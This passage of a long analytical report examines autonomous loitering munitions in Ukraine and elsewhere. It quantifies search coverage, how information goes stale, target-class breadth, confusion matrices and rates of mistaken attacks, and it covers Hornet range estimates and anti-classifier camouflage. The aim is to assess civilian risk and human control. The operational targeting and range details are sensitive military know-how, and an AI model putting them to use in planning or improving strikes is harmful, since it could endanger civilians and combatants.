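where w is the width of the camera's view. At 100 km/h, a drone with a view 0.5 kilometres wide sweeps 50 square kilometres in an hour.

If it flies in parallel lines that never overlap, 50 square kilometres are 25 percent of a 200-square-kilometre box. A drone that wanders at random sees some ground twice and covers less. To calculate how much less, divide the flight into many short stretches, each sweeping a small area s. The chance that one stretch misses a given point in a box of area A is 1 − s/A. The chance that all n stretches miss it is (1 − s/A)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−ns/A) as the stretches get shorter. Since ns is the total swept area vwT, the expected share of the box that the drone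 has seen is

coverage = 1 − exp(−vwT / A)

The mathematician Bernard Koopman developed this formula while working on the US Navy's search for submarines in the Second World War. For one hour in the 200-square-kilometre box, it gives 1 − exp(−0.25), or about 22 percent.

| Search duration | Swept area | Coverage, random path | Coverage, parallel lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 50 km² | 22% | 25% |
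| 2 hours | 100 km² | 39% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 200 km² | 63% | 100% |
| 8 hours | 400 km² | 86% | 100% |

*Box of 200 km², speed 100 km/h, width of view 0.5 km.*

Each coverage figure is also the chance that the drone sees a particular vehicle parked in the box. The first hour adds the most coverage, because the drone increasingly flies over ground it has already searched. In the supply truck example, ten minutes of random flight would cover about 75 percent of the 6-square-kilometre box. When several drones search independently, their swept areas add together, so four drones cover as much in one hour as one drone does in four hours.

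The least certain number in the formula is w, the width of the strip in which the software can recognise an object, which may be narrower than the area the camera films. According to *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026), the Hornet's cameras allow it to acquire a target from an average of 300 to 500 metres. Assuming the forward camera has a 60-degree field of view, the strip is 300 to 500 metres wide, and the drone sweeps 30 to 50 square kilometres in an hour at 100 km/h.

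Recognition also fails some of the time. If the software finds 60 percent of the trucks that cross the strip, the effective width falls from 0.5 to 0.3 kilometres, and an hour of random search has a 14 percent chance of finding a given truck instead of 22 percent. Moving trucks are slightly easier to find than parked ones because some drive into the strip. For trucks moving in random directions at 60 km/h, the swept area grows by about 9 percent.

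A weapon that detects radar signals can search a much wider area than one that uses a camera, but it can find only radars that are switched on. If a Harpy could detect a radar 10 kilometres away on either side, it would search 9,600 square kilometres over a 480-kilometre flight, 40 times as much as a camera with a view half a kilometre wide would cover on the same path.

The search area is still the whole box when the drone sees only 22 percent of it, because the commander doesn't know in advance which 22 percent that will be. Everything in the box is a possible target when the search begins, so the commander has to judge all of it beforehand. The swept area helps in estimating how many objects the software will examine.

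### How information about the area goes stale

That judgement rests on information that gets older throughout the flight. Suppose a photograph taken just before launch shows no civilian vehicles within the crew's 6-square-kilometre box. By impact, it can be almost 26 minutes old, and a car at 60 km/h can cover nearly 26 kilometres in that time. To be sure that no civilian car would enter the box, the crew would have to know about every car within 26 kilometres of it.

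The general rule is

r = u × t

where u is the speed of the traffic, t is the age of the information, and r is the distance from which something new could have arrived. The clock starts at the last look at the area, not at the start of the search. A short search at the end of a long flight can therefore rest on older information than a long search close to the launch site.

A vehicle at 60 km/h takes 20 minutes to drive the 20-kilometre stretch of highway. If all the traffic passes straight through, none of the vehicles in the photograph are still there after 20 minutes. A drone that starts 100 kilometres away and flies at 100 km/h takes an hour to arrive, and by then the traffic on the stretch has changed completely three times. The photograph can still show where the road and houses are, and perhaps that military trucks commonly use the route, but not which vehicles the drone will meet.

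A live video link gives the operator fresh information only about the ground in the camera's view, and the drone's own information also ages. Scaleout's software records each detected object's estimated position, the time of its last detection and a confidence level. It ranks the objects as possible targets and updates the ranking as new detections arrive and old ones age. If the chosen target disappears behind trees, the drone flies to the last known position and keeps searching. It resumes the pursuit as soon as it detects the target again with enough confidence.

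A truck moving at 40 km/h can travel 333 metres during 30 seconds out of sight, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about a third of a square kilometre. After five minutes, ten times as long, the circle is a hundred times larger and covers 35 square kilometres. Another truck of the same model may well be inside it, and the camera may be unable to tell the two apart.

This can turn terminal guidance into a search. If the drone loses the operator's chosen truck, moving at 40 km/h, for five minutes and then attacks the first similar one it finds, the software has in effect chosen a target within 35 square kilometres. Scaleout explains that whether the drone continues the pursuit depends partly on the age and confidence of the last sighting, but gives no limit in seconds. Such a limit would be a simple way to keep the search area small. Breaking off after 30 seconds would limit it to a third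 of a square kilometre.

### The Hornet's road-hunting campaign

Ukraine's 2026 campaign against Russian supply routes shows how these quantities work in war. An officer responsible for drones in the First Corps Azov, a unit of Ukraine's National Guard, described the campaign anonymously in *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (Altman, 2026), but declined to answer many technical questions.

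The campaign uses several types of small winged strike drone, including the Hornet and the Ukrainian Darts. Perennial Autonomy, a company owned by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, makes the Hornet. According to Shumlianskyi, it was first used in Ukraine in spring 2025. Azov tested longer-range modifications in early winter and began using them in combat in January or February 2026.

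The officer favours striking deep behind the front partly because supplies travel in larger loads there, so each hit destroys more. Near the front, supplies travel in backpacks and cars. Farther back they travel in trucks, then in long trailers, and finally by rail. A car may carry 40 litres of fuel to the front, while a tanker in the rear carries several tonnes. Deeper strikes also give the Russians a larger area to protect. They can concentrate their defences across a depth of 50 kilometres, but the officer considers this practically impossible across 300 kilometres.

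The planners divide a road into sections and assign one to each Ukrainian unit. Intelligence officers rank the types of vehicle and cargo to attack. The units then send drones to their sections "in hunting mode". One route runs from Rostov in Russia through Mariupol to Donetsk, roughly 300 kilometres by road. With a half-kilometre view, a search of the whole route covers about 150 square kilometres, less than the 10-by-20-kilometre box. The officer did not give the length of a section. A 20-kilometre section would cover 10 square kilometres, and a Hornet flying at 100 km/h would fly its full length every 12 minutes. This is a far more thorough search than the random one, which covers 22 percent of a box in an hour.

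Published ranges for the Hornet vary by a factor of five. The Azov officer gives 50 kilometres for the standard version and up to 250 for the modified one. Shumlianskyi reports Russian estimates of 130 to 145 kilometres, based on wreckage, and recorded use up to 160 kilometres from the front line. Forces News gives more than 90 miles (about 145 kilometres) and describes trials in which a balloon released the drone at 25,000 feet, which might add over 40 miles to its range.

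These figures may not measure the same thing. The 50 kilometres could be the range of the standard radio rather than the distance the battery allows. The officer's modifications included the engine and the communications, with Starlink satellite terminals on some drones, and Russian engineers may well have examined wrecks of modified drones. The reachable area is a circle of 7,900 square kilometres if the radius is 50 kilometres, 66,000 if it is 145, and 196,000 if it is 250, although much of each circle would lie on the Ukrainian side of the front.

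None of the three accounts gives the Hornet's endurance, but its range and speed set bounds on it. Shumlianskyi puts the cruising speed at 100 to 120 km/h, so the drone would take 65 to 87 minutes to fly its range of 130 to 145 km. If the modified version flies at the same speed, it would take 125 to 150 minutes to cover 250 km. The time left for searching depends on how far the drone must fly to reach the road.

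| Distance to the road section | Search time with 145 km range | Search time with 250 km range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 km | 57 min | 120 min |
| 100 km | 27 min | 90 min |
| 140 km | 3 min | 66 min |
| 240 km | out of reach | 6 min |

*Speed 100 km/h. At 120 km/h, all search times are one-sixth shorter.*

A drone with a headline range of 250 kilometres can therefore reach that distance but has no time left to search there. The same modification has its largest effect on nearer roads. At 100 kilometres, it more than triples the search time, from 27 to 90 minutes.

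The final attack is much shorter than these searches. The Hornet locks on at 300 to 500 metres and can dive at up to 200 km/h, so it flies unsupervised for about 5 to 18 seconds after an operator chooses the target. The drone has a search area only if it chooses the target itself.

The Azov officer told Altman that artificial intelligence guides the drone in the last stretch and can also recognise a type of target and attack it automatically. "If necessary, this whole process can also happen without human involvement," the officer said, but the unit's policy is that "the decision should be made exclusively by the operator". Shumlianskyi describes the same arrangement, in which the software shows the operator what types of object it has found and the operator decides which one to attack.

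The Hornet is therefore capable of a search area of at least the road section and a search duration of more than an hour. Under Azov's policy, both are zero. How crews use the drone in practice is less clear, because the officer also said that a person "usually" takes the final decision, which is weaker than "exclusively", and spoke for only one of the many units taking part. Neither account describes a technical lock that would prevent a crew from switching to the automatic mode.

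There are practical reasons to switch to automatic targeting. The officer said that it lets a unit launch several drones at once and coordinate them better, and one Azov video shows one drone watching a target while another hits it. Forces News describes footage of so many Hornets over the highway to Crimea that they pass each other in the air. Having to approve every target limits how many searches an operator can supervise. A drone that recognises a truck 300 to 500 metres ahead reaches it in 11 to 18 seconds at cruising speed, so the operator has to decide quickly or send the drone around again. With three drones over the same road, an operator could easily face two of these decisions within the same few seconds.

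An operator can still choose targets 250 kilometres away, but only if the video arrives. Starlink terminals and other links make that possible. The officer estimated that electronic warfare accounts for only about 10 percent of Russian efforts against drones. Nets, interceptor drones and people with shotguns make up much of the rest. The officer said the Russians were placing armed people every 50 metres along critical roads, which would take 400 people for a 20-kilometre section and 6,000 for the whole route from Rostov to Donetsk. If jamming is rarely the obstacle deep in the rear, Azov can keep a person choosing the targets. A more effective jammer would make that policy harder to maintain, even if the drone stayed the same.

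### A Swedish drone that chose for itself

In a test in Sweden, the crew let a drone's software choose a target while a person could still intervene. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reported in September that the drone selected and bombed a target but relied on a map that people had drawn. A Ukrainian summary of the article dates the test to January 2026 and places it at a snow-covered test range.

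The small drone found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, then flew to it and dropped an explosive on it. People had defined the mission and its limits, and someone pressed a button to start it. A pilot stood by with an unbroken link but never took over.

If the pilot could have stopped the attack until the last moment, unsupervised time was close to zero; the search area was not close to zero, because no person had picked the engineering vehicle. The test resembles the version of the supply truck attack in which the software picks the target and the operator watches, except that the link never failed. It showed that the software could find, rank and attack a target. The software ran on board and did not need a link, but the test did not show what would have happened without one.

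The size of the area the people drew is unclear. Scaleout, which supplied the software, gives "range covered" as 5 kilometres and the drone's speed as roughly 20 metres per second. If 5 kilometres is the length of the flight, the drone was in the air for about four minutes, and a camera with a view half a kilometre wide would have swept 2.5 square kilometres. If it is the drone's maximum search radius, the area could have been up to 79 square kilometres.

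The company's account may also concern a different flight. It calls the drone an Airolit S1 and lists a missile launcher vehicle, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle as target types, but no engineering vehicle. The summary of Amir's article calls the drone ALMA and links it to the arms manufacturer BAE Systems. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* uses ALMA as the name of a demonstration at BAE Systems Bofors' Winter Demo 2026, which suggests that it may not be the name of an aircraft. BAE Systems Bofors' press release about the event did not mention the strike.

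## Which kinds of object the drone may attack

The drone in the Swedish test could rank an armoured vehicle above the other objects it found because its software had sorted them into classes. The list of classes a drone may attack can matter as much as the size of the area it searches. In the supply truck example, a drone that may attack only tanks could search the 6-square-kilometre box and find no target, while one that may attack any vehicle might find a target within a minute.

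### How software assigns a class

CSIS divides automatic target recognition into three steps. The software detects a possible object of interest in the picture, classifies it (for example, as a vehicle, person or structure), and then tracks it.

A neural network usually does the classifying. Its developers show it many labelled pictures, and a training program adjusts the network until its answers match the labels. Geert De Cubber, who works on autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that the algorithm learns for itself how to connect colours, patterns and textures to the labels. If most of the trucks in the training pictures are dark green, it may learn to rely on that colour to recognise trucks.

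For each new object, the network calculates a raw score z for every class it knows. A common formula turns these scores into confidence scores between 0 and 1:

confidence in a class = exp(z of that class) / sum of exp(z) over all classes

If the raw scores are 2 for truck, 1 for bus and −2 for tank, the confidence scores are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. The software reports the class with the highest confidence score if that score passes a threshold. Here it would report a truck at a threshold of 0.6 and nothing at 0.8. A higher threshold prevents some mistakes but also makes the software miss more real trucks.

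The confidence scores in this formula always add up to 1, even if the object belongs to none of the classes. A network trained only on trucks, buses and tanks may therefore classify a tractor as a truck with a confidence of 0.9. This score means that the tractor looks much more like a truck than like a bus or a tank, not that it has a 90 percent chance of being a truck.

### The confusion matrix

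Testers measure the errors by running the software on pictures it was not trained on and counting its classifications in a table called a confusion matrix. This invented example uses 100 pictures of each type of vehicle.

| Actual object | Reported as truck | Reported as bus | Reported as tank | Not reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truck | 85 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Bus | 12 | 80 | 0 | 8 |
| Tank | 5 | 0 | 90 | 5 |

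The software is right in 255 of 300 cases, or 85 percent. But the danger to a bus depends on which classes the drone is allowed to attack. With the same software and overall accuracy, the drone would treat 12 of the 100 buses as targets if it is allowed to attack trucks, but none if it is allowed to attack only tanks.

A developer can also raise the accuracy by merging classes. If "truck" and "bus" become a single class, "vehicle", confusing the two no longer counts as an error. The software then classifies 93 trucks, 92 buses and 90 tanks correctly, and its accuracy rises to 92 percent. But a drone that may attack the "vehicle" class would treat 92 of the 100 buses as targets, instead of 12.

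The matrix also depends on the test pictures. According to CSIS, a team at Ukraine's defence ministry built a separate set of pictures for testing. For a particular Russian tank, the set includes pictures of it in different colours and camouflage, hidden in bushes and under anti-drone nets. Such pictures show how often the software misses a tank. To find out how often it mistakes something else for one, the testers also need pictures of tractors, ambulances and school buses. Without a row for ambulances, the matrix can't show how often the software would attack one.

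### A radar hunter's list of signals

A weapon that homes in on radars, such as the Harpy, can identify targets using a list that a person can read. Radars send out pulses, and each type has its own range of frequencies, pulse lengths and pulse rates. The weapon measures these values and compares them with the entries on its list. An entry might specify a frequency of 3 gigahertz, pulses of 1 microsecond and 1,000 pulses a second, with a tolerance for each. A bus doesn't send out such pulses, so it cannot match the entry.

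An image classifier stores what it has learned across thousands or millions of numbers, with no comparable entry for "truck". Its developers have to test it to find out which objects it accepts.

A list of signals can still be too broad. An entry that accepts any pulsed signal between 2 and 4 gigahertz covers many military radars, but also those of many airports and large ships. A signal also does not show who owns the radar. If both sides use the same air-defence system, the weapon needs a restricted search area to avoid attacking its own side.

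### Why the number of classes misleads

The number of classes on a drone's target list is a poor measure of how much it may attack, because some classes are much broader than others. One manufacturer may list "vehicle" as a single class, while another lists twenty models of army truck. The second list is twenty times as long but covers far fewer objects.

Two Ukrainian products show that a longer list of target classes can cover a narrower range of objects. According to CSIS, the targeting module ZIR can identify infantry, civilian automobiles, minivans, trucks, air-defence systems, artillery, armoured vehicles and tanks. These eight classes include people and most of the traffic on an ordinary road. The Saker Scout, a Ukrainian quadcopter, can reportedly identify 64 types of military object. Its list is eight times as long but much narrower, if all 64 types really are military.

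Software may be able to recognise objects that it isn't allowed to attack. ZIR's class for civilian automobiles could help a drone avoid them. The class "bus" in the confusion matrix has the same use, because without it the software would probably report many more buses as trucks. Adding a class to the recognition list can therefore reduce mistaken attacks, while adding one to the attack list exposes more objects to attack.

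### What became of the Saker Scout's 64 types

Ukraine's defence ministry described the Saker Scout as a reconnaissance drone when approving it in September 2023. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Ministry of Defense demonstrated Ukrainian drone with artificial intelligence* (2023), the system recognises enemy vehicles and records their coordinates. Shephard Media's *Ukraine approves artifiicial intelligence-enabled Saker drone for use in combat* adds that separate FPV drones then use these coordinates to attack. A military expert quoted in Espreso's *Saker Scout AI drone opens era of powerful changes on battlefield* called this the system's main task.

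*Ukraine deploys AI-powered autonomous attack drone*, The Decoder's summary of a New Scientist report, states that the drone could identify 64 types of object. According to the summary, New Scientist called the drone's use in autonomous attack mode the first confirmed use of a "killer robot", while the manufacturer confirmed that it was testing this mode on a "small scale".

The following January, Kasapoglu wrote in *Ukraine Military Situation Report* that, according to the manufacturer, the drone could detect, identify and engage 64 types of Russian target. The number had earlier described the types it could recognise. Like New Scientist, he treated the drone's deployment as a first, calling it the first verified use of fully autonomous drones in battle. Neither account names the 64 types or says how often the software confuses them.

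Later reports suggest that such attacks did not become routine. CSIS found that AI on Ukrainian strike drones was still limited to basic recognition and tracking. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer killed* (August 2026) reported that the only large-scale use of machine vision by either side had been to lock onto targets that an operator had already chosen.

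Russian claims about target recognition are also in doubt. In October 2023, *Russian forces use new drone that autonomously identifies targets* (Ivashkiv, 2023) reported that a new version of the Lancet could identify different types of target. The Institute for the Study of War later described a video from January 2024 in which a Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. The following month, Western experts questioned whether the Lancet could recognise objects reliably. Neither the video nor the manufacturer's claim gives an error rate.

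### Better ways to measure breadth

A better measure is the share of the objects present that the list covers. Suppose the 100 vehicles on the 20-kilometre stretch of highway are 70 cars, 20 trucks, 7 vans and 3 buses. Six of the trucks belong to the army, and all the other vehicles are civilian. The table compares three lists, assuming that the software makes no mistakes and that only the army drives the twenty truck models.

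| Permitted targets | Number of classes | Vehicles covered | Share of these that are military |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicles | 1 | 100 | 6% |
| Trucks | 1 | 20 | 30% |
| Twenty army truck models | 20 | 6 | 100% |

The list with the most target classes covers the smallest share of the vehicles on this highway. The share a list covers depends on the location, because the class "truck" would include a much larger share of the vehicles at an army depot than here. To compare two drones, testers would need to apply both lists to the same mix of objects, preferably one from the area where the drones will operate.

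The last column shows whether a target class includes both civilian and military objects. De Cubber told RFE/RL that software trained on military buses should not extend the class to school buses. Even perfect recognition of a truck may not show whether it is military, because the Russian manufacturers KAMAZ and Ural sell trucks to civilians as well as to the army. A photograph in Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* shows a Hornet about to hit a "buhanka". Soldiers and civilians both drive this Soviet-designed van, so the model of van alone does not show who is inside.

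Whether the list includes people needs a separate answer, because a person can surrender or be wounded while the drone is on its way. A drone can still kill people when its list includes only objects. The Saker Scout reportedly attacked objects such as tanks and not people, but The Decoder pointed out that its explosions could kill people without a human order.

Who can change the list of target classes, and how quickly, also matters. An operator may be able to switch on a class in seconds if the software is already trained to recognise it. Adding a new class takes longer, because someone has to collect pictures and retrain the network. Ukrainian developers prefer small networks partly because they can retrain them quickly, according to CSIS. CSIS also reports that the team behind Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises aircraft by their sound, needs about a week to collect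 enough recordings of a new type of drone, and then updates all the sensors remotely. Collecting images may take more or less time, but a list in a brochure could be out of date within weeks.

These measures could fit on one line of a data sheet, and a commander would learn far more from them than from "64 types". For example, a drone's list might cover 20 percent of the vehicles on a specified road and include no people. Of the vehicles covered, 30 percent might be military, and only the manufacturer might be able to add a class.

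### From radars to armour to people

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, report that the main loitering munition in operation until about 2015 was the Harpy, which attacks radars. Targets then expanded to armoured vehicles and even individual people, whom a drone could identify by facial recognition. Simmons-Edler and colleagues name the Kargu-2 as a leading example and count at least 14 other models whose specifications suggest they can follow or attack individual people autonomously.

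This clearly widens what the drones can do, but it is weaker evidence of how they are used, and according to the same paper, manufacturers and governments are often vague about both. A drone that can follow a person may still need an operator to choose that person. Facial recognition is also hard to place on a measure of breadth, because it can limit a drone to one named person, far fewer targets than the class "person", which covers everyone in the area.

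In 2026, Russian drones also attacked objects that do not fit the sequence from radars to armour to people. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) reports that Russian forces used V2U drones with AI guidance to attack petrol stations in Kharkiv in May. In the same article, Serhii Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian presidential adviser, said that an operator could tell such a drone to fly in a certain direction until it sees the first warehouse. The operator would then be specifying only a class of target, and the software would choose the building.

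On 6 July, a Russian drone killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had sent it to the station, where it chose a target on its own in the final part of the flight, The Insider reported, citing The New York Times. The software had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded before it reached a tank. A target list with propane tanks as its only class would be as short as possible, but at a city petrol station every object it covers is probably civilian.

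### How the Hornet marks and ranks vehicles

Videos from the Azov corps show how recognition software presents its results to an operator. OSINTukraine's *Ukrainian one-way attack drones adopt AI-assisted targeting while keeping humans in control* (2025) summarises an analysis of them by the German newspaper BILD. The software draws green boxes around possible targets and purple boxes around those it has recognised. When the operator approves an attack with the cursor, the box turns red. The operator can also tell the software which objects are most important.

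That summary doesn't name the drone. Khomenko's *Ukraine Deploys Ex-Google CEO–Backed AI Hornet Drones Against Russian Logistics*, again citing BILD, describes a similar process for the Hornet, except that the software also ranks the objects. A camera can distinguish a fuel tanker from an ordinary truck, but it can't show whether a closed trailer holds the cargo that Azov's intelligence officers have asked for.

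Neither account explains how the ranking works. A simple method would multiply each class's priority by the software's confidence that it has recognized the object correctly. Suppose a fuel tanker has priority 3 and an ordinary truck has priority 2. If the software is 60 percent confident about the tanker and 95 percent confident about the truck, the tanker scores 1.8 and the truck scores 1.9, so the truck ranks first. The operator can overrule this order, but someone with only 11 to 18 seconds to decide may well accept the first suggestion.

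The Hornet's list of target classes is not public. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War said the drone can recognise a Russian truck or armoured vehicle even without a connection to its pilot, but that the exact role of AI remains unclear. The manufacturer declined to comment on the piloting system, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), a republished France 24 investigation.

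Euromaidan Press' *So many Ukrainian AI drones are hunting Russian trucks* concludes from published videos that many Hornets are programmed to look for trucks. This is likely, but the videos would look much the same if the software marked every vehicle and the operators chose the trucks. Shumlianskyi reports that some Hornets changed target and attacked infantry, and suggests that Russian mobile fire teams, who shoot at drones, may be on the list of priority targets. An operator with a working link could have redirected those drones, so these attacks do not show that the software has a target class for people.

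Soldiers from Ukraine's Khartia brigade told 24 Канал in March 2026 that the Bumblebee, another drone linked to Eric Schmidt, can pick out a specific target from "a whole database" and attack it with or without a pilot. That phrase leaves the number of target classes unclear.

Official descriptions do not make clear when a human approves the strike. In Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026), the defence ministry says that software takes over navigation and targeting once a drone reaches its assigned area. The software automatically marks a valid target and steers the final dive after locking on. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology initiative, told RFE/RL that strikes are "always authorized by a human". Both statements can be true if the operator approves the target after the software marks it and before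 the drone locks on.

The ministry also says its software tells real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat. According to Shumlianskyi, the standard Hornet has only daylight cameras, although Russian sources began reporting a thermal version in early spring 2026. Most Hornets would therefore have to rely on shape and texture, which paint can alter.

### Striped trucks

Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) reports that pro-Russian bloggers began showing military trucks with zebra stripes in late May 2026. TWZ's *Russian Trucks Get Dazzle Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (2026) describes white paint over the usual dark green on most of the truck, including the wheels. Some Ural and KAMAZ trucks had fairly straight stripes, while others had a swirling pattern.

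The stripes make a truck look unlike the pictures the software trained on, which engineers call being "out of distribution", though a person can still see the truck. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that developers would need to retrain the software on thousands of images of painted vehicles. The Russians could then change the pattern, and developers would have to retrain the software again. Humphreys and De Cubber were reasoning from how classifiers work, and neither reported a test on a Hornet. An Azov officer told Altman in June that the Russians had no effective countermeasure yet.

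In 2023, Russia put tyres on the wings of some of its aircraft. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that the tyres made it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane.

If the paint works, it could make an autonomous drone more dangerous to civilians. In the highway example, 6 of the 20 trucks are military. If paint hides three of them from the software, it still recognises the 14 civilian trucks, and the military share of the trucks it finds falls from 30 percent to 18. The paint makes military trucks easier for a human operator to identify, because hardly any civilian would paint a truck like that. Developers could also add a "striped truck" class, which would be narrower than "truck" and almost entirely military until the Russians changed the paint.

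### Ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar

The broadest list of target types in any reported Ukrainian attack comes from a test that reportedly took place around mid-2024 near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, two towns on the eastern front. New Scientist disclosed the test on 10 June 2026, after an interview with Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, at a press event hosted by Ukraine's embassy in London.

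dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* (2026) describes the flight. Ten quadcopters followed a program that took them 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes. They then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets on its own. "There is no connection to the drone at all," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). He added that nobody could see the video and that "everything it sees will be killed".

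If the drones had no link from launch, each was unsupervised for at least the ten minutes of the approach, plus the search and the attack. dev.ua says they searched within a given radius but does not state the radius or how long the search could last.

"Everything" probably means anything that the software recognised as a person or a vehicle, because recognition software has to ignore trees and houses in order to find anything. That is only two classes, but they would cover nearly 100 percent of the people and vehicles in the area, including wounded soldiers, medics, any civilians who had stayed, and Ukrainian soldiers who had strayed into it. The risk to Ukraine's own side is a practical objection as well as a legal one. According to OSINTukraine, Sergey Sumlenny, who heads a research centre in Berlin, told BILD in December 2025 that fully automatic strikes were not in use because the chaotic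 front made it too easy to hit friendly equipment.

There is little evidence of what the ten drones did. They sent back no video, so pilots flew other drones to the area afterwards to look for the results. Kokhanovskyy says they found "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Niles, in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, describes this as two dead soldiers and a destroyed truck, while dev.ua mentions several soldiers.

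Kokhanovskyy's role in the test is also uncertain. Niles writes that his aircraft carried out the attack and that his company sent the piloted drones. According to PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat*, he said that his current company, Aero Center, took no part but that he had first-hand information. dev.ua attributes the test to the Ukrainian military. These accounts could all be true if he worked for another company at the time, but nobody else has publicly described the test under their own name.

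Niles reports that Ukrainian military officials did not answer New Scientist's questions about the test. Officials at a news conference said people make the final decision. Ukraine reportedly bans AI from the final stage of attacks on people, although officials said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. Kokhanovskyy said the existing restrictions had kept the project from going further. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and that drones without a link may leave no operator logs or video for investigators to check.

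Tom's Hardware calls the interview the most compelling evidence yet that an AI has killed people at its sole discretion. The interview is good evidence that someone in the industry was willing to describe such an attack, but weak evidence of how the attack went. An inspection can find bodies and a burnt truck, but it can't easily show what killed the soldiers or when, especially since artillery and piloted drones were killing people on the same front. Photographs of the area just before the attack would help rule out older damage, but none of these accounts mentions any.

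If one drone caused each death and one hit the truck, the inspection also leaves seven of the ten drones unaccounted for. They may have crashed, missed, found nothing, hit the same targets, or hit something the piloted drones did not detect, such as a person who crawled away. Without a record of what each drone recognised and attacked, nobody can fill in even one row of a confusion matrix.

The deaths of two soldiers also do not prove that the software chose people as targets. If one drone hit the truck and the explosion killed two soldiers beside it, the piloted drones would have found the same scene even if "truck" had been the only class on the list.

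## Estimating mistaken attacks from area, time and object classes

The drones in the Chasiv Yar test left no record of their mistakes, but a simple model can estimate how often a drone searching alone will attack the wrong object. The model's inputs are the area the drone sweeps, the number of objects there that resemble its targets, and the software's error rates.

Researchers at the US Air Force Institute of Technology developed the model for small winged munitions that search for targets and attack them without an operator. David Jacques and Robert Leblanc first set it out in 1998, according to *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic* (Rosario, 2007). Analysts had traditionally rated a munition by its probability of killing the target. That figure left out the search, during which the munition could fly past the target without recognising it or attack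 something else first.

The Air Force's main project of this kind was the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System. *Cooperative Behavior Schemes for Improving the Effectiveness of Autonomous Wide Area Search* (Gillen, 2001) lists air-defence sites, missile launchers, tanks and artillery as the main targets for such munitions. *Cooperative Control Simulation Validation Using Applied Probability Theory* (Schulz, 2003) reports that the US Army was considering a similar weapon that weighed about 100 pounds (45 kilograms) and could cruise for 45 minutes.

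### From look-alikes to a rate per square kilometre

A false target is an object the software may mistake for one it is meant to attack, such as a tractor that looks like a tank from above. In the model, false targets are scattered at random in a Poisson distribution, so knowing where one is does not help predict where another will be.

Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, multiplies the density of false targets by the probability that the munition attacks one it encounters. Suppose an area has 0.1 tractors per square kilometre and the software reports 5 percent of tractors as tanks. A drone that may attack tanks will make 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 mistaken attacks per square kilometre, or one for every 200 square kilometres it sweeps.

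If there are several types of false target, their contributions add up:

f = d₁e₁ + d₂e₂ + d₃e₃ + …

Here f is the rate of mistaken attacks per square kilometre, d is the density of one type of object, and e is the probability that the software reports such an object as any class the drone may attack. Each e is the sum of the object's confusion matrix entries for all the permitted classes. If the drone may attack both tanks and radar vehicles, mistaking one for the other does not count as an error.

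In this invented example, the crew first permits only tanks and then adds radar vehicles.

| Object | Number per km² | Reported as tank | Reported as radar vehicle | Contribution to f, tanks only | Contribution to f, both classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Civilian truck | 0.25 | 2% | 3% | 0.005 | 0.0125 |
| Tractor | 0.10 | 5% | 2.5% | 0.005 | 0.0075 |
| Total | | | | 0.010 | 0.020 |

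Adding "radar vehicle" doubles f. Adding "truck" instead would raise f about 22-fold, to 0.22, if the software recognises 85 percent of civilian trucks as trucks. Most of these mistaken attacks would happen even though the software had correctly recognised a truck, because the class covers both civilian and military trucks.

The symbol α has different meanings in the original papers. Jacques uses it for the rate called f here, while Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, use it for the density of false targets. With an error probability of 5 percent, the density is 20 times the rate.

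### The chance of a mistaken attack

Dividing the sweep into many small patches, as in the derivation of the coverage formula, gives a chance of exp(−fS) that the drone covers S square kilometres without a mistaken attack. If the area contains no real target,

chance of a mistaken attack = 1 − exp(−fS)

The drone that searched the 200-square-kilometre box swept 50 square kilometres in an hour. The chance of a mistaken attack is 39 percent at f = 0.01, where fS is 0.5, and 63 percent at f = 0.02.

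The product fS is the average number of mistaken attacks the software would call for if the drone only reported them and kept flying. The chance of a mistaken attack grows more slowly than fS because a drone that destroys itself on impact can carry out only one.

Now suppose the area contains one real target, equally likely to be anywhere in it, which the software recognises with probability q. The drone can attack the target only if it gets there before it attacks something else. If the target lies a fraction x of the way through the sweep, the drone gets that far with probability exp(−fSx). The average over all positions, from x = 0 to x = 1, is (1 − exp(−fS)) / (fS), so

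chance of attacking the real target = q(1 − exp(−fS)) / (fS)

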